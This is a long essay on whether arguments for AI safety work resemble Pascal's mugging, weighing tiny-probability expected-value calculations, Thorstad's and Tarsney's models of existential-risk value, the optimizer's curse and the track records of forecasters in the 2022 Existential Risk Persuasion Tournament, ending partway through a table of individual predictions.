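The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented inputs. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together they cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001

The average share is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction. If extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, that share saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. Other assumptions give very different answers.

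| People working on the problem | Their combined cut in risk | Average share | Expected lives saved per person, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 point | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 points | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

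Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The average can also mislead someone deciding whether to join the field. If the people already in it have taken the most useful jobs, the next person adds less than the average. And some work may backfire, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. Someone with a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance of causing one has a net share of only one in a million. If she can't tell which chance is larger, she doesn't know whether she should join.

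It is also unclear whether she should consider her own share or the group's. Another of Thornley's readers argued that the worry about mugging must be mistaken whenever many tiny contributions add up to a large change. If all 10,000 people in the first calculation stay away because they each treat a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference as negligible, the risk stays a percentage point higher, and 80 million more people die in expectation. Barrett's rule of ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to this result if everyone follows it and sets the threshold above one in a million.

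This is a strong argument for the group to act but a weaker one for any single member to join. She controls only her own choice, and if the other 9,999 will do the work anyway, her joining still changes the risk by only one in a million. She could decline to join and still want her government to fund the whole effort.

### Everyday one-in-a-million risks

Whether one in a million is small enough to ignore can be judged partly by how people treat similar risks elsewhere. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that safety engineers routinely deal with such odds. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash on a given flight is below one in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators. A pilot who skipped the training would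 almost certainly never crash because of it, but people admire the diligent pilot and don't consider him a victim of Pascal's mugging. Lewis says the same of engineers who inspect buildings, which collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million years of use.

A building inspector has much better odds of making a difference than an AI safety worker, so their careers are not a close parallel. If she lowers the chance of collapse by one in a million at each of 5,000 buildings, she has about a 0.5% chance of preventing a collapse over her career. In the calculation above, an AI safety worker's whole career gives a one-in-a-million chance of success, though far more is at stake. Voting, another of Lewis's examples, has closer odds but takes only an hour. The best parallel is asteroid defence, which most people are glad somebody works on. Some people spend whole careers on it, though Lewis puts the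 risk at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and the chance that any one astronomer prevents an impact must be smaller still.

How we divide a risk also affects whether it falls below a fixed threshold. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *Pascal's Mugging* notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as one in 5.2 billion per minute. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury, which comes to roughly one in six over 60 years of daily crossings. He therefore suggests that we shouldn't dismiss a risk as Pascalian if any reasonable way of dividing it gives a probability of at least one in a million. He leaves open whether far smaller probabilities, such as 10⁻⁶⁰, should be treated differently.

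The rule is generous, but it stops people from dismissing a risk as Pascalian just because it is inconvenient. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* that people mostly call a risk Pascalian when taking it seriously would require them to change their lives. People don't apply the label to the fear that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear.

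Greaves and MacAskill make a similar comparison with seat belts, since driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They put the chance that $1 billion would avert an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000, which is ten times higher, but that is the chance for society as a whole. A donor who gives $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance, and has to decide whether to consider her gift alone or as part of the billion that ten million such donors could raise together.

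### Numbers that rest on little evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can check estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of similar drivers. No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. For extinction caused by AI, there are neither records of comparable events nor a theory to extrapolate from, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want us to ask for evidence for these estimates, as we would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

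A forecaster's record on other questions does little to show whether her estimate of a very small risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take around 100 million forecasts to show she was the worse forecaster under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The same formula suggests that detecting a forecaster who never went below 10% would take something like 10,000 forecasts, still far more than most people ever make.

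This objection is much stronger than the usual accusation of Pascalian reasoning because a higher probability estimate would not answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, possibly including a halt to AI development, so they want to know what the 1% is based on.

One reader replied by asking how, if the risk is so hard to estimate, they could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk. Their partial answer is that people who want the state to limit others' freedom should have to justify their estimates. This seems a fair rule for laws, but it doesn't support their own confident claim about what restrictions would do. It also doesn't cover private choices. They say such forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, so someone choosing a career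 can still act on her best guess.

Missing data isn't evidence of safety either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that fitting a trend to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology, and people fear future technology. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because we can see whose predictions about AI progress come true. That is a good reason to forecast AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, but it doesn't answer their objection to extinction forecasts.

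One version of the objection tries to measure how much we don't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) describes a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face in six has a star, so the Belief in a star, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star, but a listener could not tell from that number that half the die was unknown.

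The same thing can happen with p(doom). In Lohn's scheme, an expert who says 25% might have strong evidence, of which a quarter points to catastrophe and three-quarters against. Or she might have almost no evidence (0.1% for, 0.3% against) and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Lohn also shows that two groups with estimates of 0.1% and 25% could agree exactly on how strong the case for catastrophe is, and differ only about the case against it and how much they don't know.

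This doesn't automatically help the sceptics. Lohn warns that admitting so much ignorance could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy. But Plausibility measures only the lack of evidence against a scenario, so it can be high for any scenario that nobody has studied. Lohn concedes that these figures, too, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, thinks ignorance about a claim should usually lower the probability we give it. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he criticizes an argument he attributes to Richard Yetter Chappell, among others. Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so showing that a longtermist claim is probably false doesn't refute it. Thorstad replies that almost anyone can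 name a scenario with enormous stakes. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that because countless specific stories about the far future compete with one another, most must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who gives a particular story 1% has to argue for that figure.

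Chappell answered that he was explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were only illustrative. He also thinks the carols are far less credible than the claim in dispute, the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for perhaps a million years or more.

Chappell is right that calling a claim "probably false" doesn't refute an expected-value argument. But the 1% still needs a defence, and Thorstad is right that the argument gets much weaker when it relies on several such claims. If five independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is one in 10 billion. However, the claims Thorstad disputes are mostly about how long the future will last and how many people will live in it, and someone can worry that AI will kill her children without accepting any of them.

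### Counting only people now alive

A commenter on Brennan's post made a related objection to the usual reply. When critics of longtermism mention Pascal, they may mean the small chance that septillions of people will ever live. A high p(doom) makes that chance smaller, which strengthens their complaint. The commenter agreed that a 10% risk of extinction would be a serious problem whatever anyone thinks about the far future.

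We can test how strong the case is without future generations. The calculation below, again only an illustration, uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, and assumes that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. At about $4,000 per life, spending the same $1 billion on bednets would save 250,000 people.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
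|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

AI safety becomes more cost-effective than bednets when the risk reaches about 0.3%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasting experts, barely above that threshold, and 3% among AI experts, well above it. The threshold depends on a guess about how much the spending achieves. If $1 billion prevented only 0.1% of catastrophes, the risk would have to be about 3%. The threshold also rises a little because bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

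There is a serious case for work on AI safety that doesn't depend on benefits to future generations. It is an ordinary cost-benefit argument with very uncertain inputs, not a Pascal's mugging. The case is strong for anyone who puts the risk at 1% or more and thinks money can reduce it at something like the assumed rate, but it fails at 0.01%.

The astronomical numbers are necessary for a bolder claim, that AI safety beats nearly everything else by a huge margin even if the risk is very low. If the calculation counts 10²⁴ future lives, a 0.01% risk is enough for $1 billion to save 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, and whether the risk is 0.01% or 10% hardly affects the conclusion. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fairest here, because someone who relies on this calculation has little reason to find out how likely the catastrophe is.

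## Do these arguments invite mistakes in the numbers?

A careful person with no stake in the answer can still be wrong by a factor of millions when a calculation multiplies a guess by 10²⁴ future lives. The error often comes from an unstated assumption, such as how long humanity will last if it survives this century.

### What survival is worth if the danger continues

Most people would expect a higher risk of extinction to make preventing it more valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that on many assumptions the reverse is true. He starts from a simple model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The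 expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival brings the value of the century itself, v, plus the value of what comes after, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The project therefore gains:

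f × r × v/r = f × v

If every century is as dangerous as this one, the value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, because people who survive this century face the same risk in the next. It is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

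This greatly reduces Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, but it doesn't reverse their conclusion. On their figures, $1 billion cuts the risk by 10⁻⁵, which gains an expected 10¹⁹ lives if 10²⁴ are to come. With ten billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk, survival is worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, so the same money gains 500,000. That is $2,000 per life, still half the price of saving a life with bednets, but a donor who doubted the 10⁻⁵ could easily prefer the bednets. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he denies that its value is astronomical.

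Perhaps future centuries will be worth more than this one because more people will live in them. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth under several assumptions about growth, and expresses it as a multiple of the present century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
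| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

The huge numbers all depend on a low risk of extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is likely in every century can't also use them.

### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, keeps both the high risk and the huge value by assuming that the danger will soon pass. If the danger lasts N centuries, nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk comes from:

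f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × (value of a safe future)

The first two terms are the extra chance of surviving this century, and the third is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. Here is the value of a 10% cut when the risk during that period is 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
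| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of high risk has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of the coming year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on protection. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

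Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little in the work of either to explain how wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. But the model assumes that societies spend their money optimally and that the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Finally, settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord, however, puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century and total existential risk this century at one in six, so removing the natural risks would barely change the total.

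Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that a superintelligent AI might end the danger by managing every other risk, saying the question is too difficult to address in a paper. This is a large gap, because anyone who expects such a system this century can accept everything else he says and still believe that the dangerous period will be short.

### Assumptions inside published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad looks for the same problem in particular calculations. Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, counting that 10⁻⁸ as a chance that humanity survives for a billion years. If the risk per century is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires it to be below about 1.8 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%,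 roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds trivial may therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, unless the time of perils hypothesis is true.

He also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked what $250 billion spent on biosecurity would achieve if it cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three ways of estimating the risk gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for good global health programmes. Their calculation leaves out the other dangers that could end humanity in the meantime.

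| Assumption | Cost per year of life, 20% total risk per century | Cost per year of life, 1% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Spending lowers biological risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Spending lowers it in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's other complaint is that longtermists calculate how many people a planet or galaxy could hold and then assume it will be full. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills us. MacAskill's illustration uses 5 × 10¹⁶. The low projection is also speculative, since it holds one birth rate fixed for millennia, and it leaves out digital minds. But the two figures differ about a million-fold, and the argument multiplies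 by whichever one is used, which is a good reason not to quote either as though it were a measurement.

### Does a small credence settle it?

Chappell made his point about a 1% chance of enormous stakes in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). He was replying in part to a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where Thorstad called the hypothesis probably false. Chappell wants people to average over every model they take seriously rather than rely on the most likely one.

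To illustrate his point, suppose someone gives 99% credence to a constant risk of 20% per century, and 1% to a risk that stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 0.1 centuries of expected survival if the risk is constant and about 160,000 if it falls. Weighted by credence, the average gain is about 1,600 centuries, almost all of it from the 1% scenario.

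The earlier version of Thorstad's argument is flawed because it leaves out that average, and the published version doesn't fix this by calling the case for the hypothesis inconclusive. But the average depends almost entirely on the 1% credence in the hypothesis. If the credence is one in a million, the gain is about a quarter of a century. If it is 10⁻¹⁵, the gain is back to a tenth of a century. Chappell accepts that a person may sincerely give a claim an extremely small credence, as he does with Pascal's mugger, so he and Thorstad mostly disagree about how plausible the hypothesis is.

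Thorstad points out in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that for the values to be enormous, the risk would have to fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude and never rise again. He doesn't find it obvious that this deserves a credence of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He also warns that longtermists rely on small credences in the same way when they discuss population size, moral duties and decision theory, and he thinks they might get away with it once but probably not a dozen times.

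One of Chappell's readers argued that the charge of overconfidence also applies to someone who gives the hypothesis 10%. She sounds modest compared with someone who gives it 10⁻²⁰, but she has to believe that the chance of extinction in some distant century is tiny, which sounds overconfident too. The reader later withdrew the objection. If the risk of extinction in the Nth century is 1/N, which is hardly a reckless claim, the expected length of the future is infinite.

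That is correct, but the sum grows very slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six the next, one in seven after that, and so on. Over the next billion years, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is about 58. If the risk stayed at one in five, the expected number would be four. Risk that falls this gradually produces an astronomical total only if later centuries are also worth far more than this one, or if there is no end date.

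### Influence that fades

Thorstad asks how long humanity would last after a successful intervention, while Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long the intervention would keep making a difference. Tarsney considers a philanthropist with $1 million, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on global health. To get a deliberately conservative estimate for spending on existential risk, he supposes that if everyone alive worked only on reducing that risk for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of surviving that millennium by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

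Later events can wipe out the difference. Humanity might survive the millennium and die out anyway, or it might die out and another intelligent species might take its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), and it lasts 1/r years on average. A civilisation that stays on Earth enjoys about six billion years of healthy life per year, so the expected gain is roughly:

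2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or about one such event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls that threshold extremely demanding.

The result changes if people eventually settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so their resources grow with the cube of time. Spending on existential risk then does more good than spending on global health if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about one event in 7,400 years. The calculation is very sensitive to r, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. At one event in 10,000 years, spending on existential risk does about three times as much good, and at one in 100,000 years it does 33,000 times as much.

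Other inputs matter nearly as much. Thorstad reran the model with settlers who take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away. The threshold fell almost tenfold, and at the rate where Tarsney had found a tie, global health became 500 times better than reducing existential risk. But Tarsney's figure for what $1 million achieves is probably far too low. If it is raised to 10⁻¹⁰ and the future civilisation on Earth is made a hundred times more valuable, reducing existential risk is better even without space travel whenever r is below 0.006 per year.

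Tarsney then does what Chappell recommends and averages over his uncertainty. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less, the money does at least 47 times more good when spent on existential risk. The case holds for someone who maximizes expected value however small the probabilities. But on some reasonable views, most of the advantage comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though on more favorable views the probability is above 10⁻⁸. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

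### Choosing the highest estimate

A different error appears when people compare many options, even if the errors in each estimate average out to zero. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated, so it tends to turn out worse than expected. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimate of each has a typical error of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With a hundred such options, it would be about 2.5.

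The usual remedy is to start from what options of this kind typically achieve, called the prior, and to move towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the formula is:

adjusted value = m + (x − m) × σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here m is the average value of such options, σ is how widely they vary, x is the estimate and s is its typical error. If options average 0 and vary by about 1, and someone estimates one at 100 with a typical error of 10, the adjusted value is 100 × 1/(1 + 100), or about 1. The table shows what happens when the error grows with the estimate, as it usually does with speculative projects.

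| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The projects with larger claimed benefits are worth less after adjustment. A donor who compared the raw estimates would choose the last of the three projects, although the first is the best.

That result depends on the bell curve, which makes a true value of 100 practically impossible. Under a heavy-tailed prior, extreme values are rare but still plausible. If one option in 10,000 has a true value of 100 or more, and the chance of exceeding any large value falls with the square of that value, the estimate of 100 shrinks only to about 97. A donor therefore can't use the formula to judge an extremely high estimate until she has decided how common extremely valuable projects are.

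Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended this kind of adjustment in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Coverage Critic (2019) disputes his claim that it is straightforward. A donor considering malaria nets can base a prior on the results of earlier health programmes, but attempts to prevent extinction have no such record, so the prior is another guess. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* also points out that a figure that already combines the evidence with prior beliefs needs no further shrinking. Greaves and MacAskill present their 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as a considered judgement of that sort. The optimizer's curse is a greater danger for someone who multiplies rough guesses for fifty causes and funds the one with the highest result.

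### When the argument itself may be wrong

When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that is the probability if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the disaster, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a scientist argues that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the scientist's figure and makes up almost all of the total risk.

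One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess, because Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Slips are common even among people who study error. Smith and Winkler published *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) because a faulty simulation had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment. Thorstad's text values one case at 160 centuries, while his table gives 16. The general conclusions of both papers survived, as did Bostrom's after his ten-billion-fold slip.

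The formula pulls extreme estimates, both low and high, towards the middle. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if so. Her overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. If a pessimist's argument gives 99%, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if so, his overall estimate should be about 72%. Someone whose argument gives 10% will hardly need to change it for a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

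Chappell relies on this paper when he says that a model with low stakes can't rule out high ones. The same reasoning casts doubt on a donor's estimate of how much her money will help, since that is also a tiny number from a fallible argument. The $1 billion grant, for example, supposedly cuts the risk by 10⁻⁵. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis behind that figure is wrong, and that if it is, the money could move the risk by one percentage point in either direction, for instance by slowing dangerous research or speeding it up. If the two directions are equally likely, they cancel out, and the grant still cuts the risk by 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. If harm is slightly more likely, at 51% to 49%, the possible error adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk, and the grant does more harm than good. With 10²⁴ lives to come, that two-point gap changes the expected result from about 10¹⁹ lives saved to about 10¹⁹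 lives lost.

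## Are people who accept the stakes worse forecasters?

Nobody can check an estimate of how many future lives a donation saves, but many people who worry about extinction have also made predictions that can now be checked. The largest comparison between them and more sceptical forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction. The estimates of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI mentioned above come from this tournament.

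### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The other 89 were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war or extinction risk in general. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then spent four months discussing them in teams and revising. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it paid bonuses on long-run questions for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

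The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave a high risk estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement probably comes from a general outlook rather than from knowledge about AI.

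Debate hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation and felt freer to do that on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower risk estimates.

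This is the tournament's best evidence that accepting the stakes degrades reasoning, but it also has explanations that don't involve bad reasoning. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People whose colleagues are nearly all worried will tend to overestimate how worried strangers are. The superforecasters were also just as hard to persuade.

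Neither group is a clean sample of people who accept astronomical-stakes arguments. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, but attending a meetup doesn't mean accepting the arguments. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results guessed that the experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which would be a selection effect.

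### Who was right about the next three years?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
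| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' forecasts made the four results about 65 times more likely than the superforecasters' forecasts did, if the results are treated as independent. But all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected, so together they provide closer to one or two questions' worth of evidence.

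The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts also expected faster change in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

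Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurately people predicted the next few years and how likely they thought long-run risks such as extinction were.

That is the most direct evidence on whether worried people forecast worse, and it counts against the claim that they do. The result isn't strong, though, because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. A modest difference in skill could easily have gone unnoticed.

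The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel on AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale of technologies where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

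Even so, the panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. It forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

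Estimates of disaster depend heavily on this kind of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if capabilities advance slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if they advance rapidly. A forecaster who has underestimated the pace of AI progress may therefore have set the risk too low by her own reasoning, even if she is right about everything else.

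### How calibrated are worried forecasters?

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's forecasts for 2025, which allows a closer look at calibration among people who are mostly very worried. Most respondents came to the survey through a newsletter and social media account about AI. Three-quarters of all respondents saw a more than 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction.

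| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

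These forecasters dread AI, but they did not consistently exaggerate it. They overestimated how much the public would share their concern, were roughly right about test scores, and predicted barely half of the actual revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

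Roughly a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that contained it was 87% for the software test, 70% for the cybersecurity contests and 58% for revenue. Over the seven questions that asked for ranges, the average was 77%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. That is good for such exercises, where people usually give ranges that are far too narrow. But seven questions are few, a single surprise such as the revenue figure can throw off many respondents at once, and the survey had no comparable group of sceptics. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but chance could easily explain the difference.

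### Individual track records

Results for groups don't show how well the people whose views spread furthest forecast. Yudkowsky is the most influential of these people, and by 2022 he was writing as though AI was almost certain to cause human extinction. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also takes the risk seriously, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that readers should not give Yudkowsky's view special weight, because he has a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions.

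To compare individuals fairly, the table counts only predictions with a date and an outcome that anyone can check, whoever made them. It includes the tournament's superforecasters because they are the sceptics with the best-documented dated forecasts.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010 | It had not arrived by late 2026 | Much too fast |
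| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute builds AI beyond human level by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not | Much too fast |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result | It happened | Too slow |
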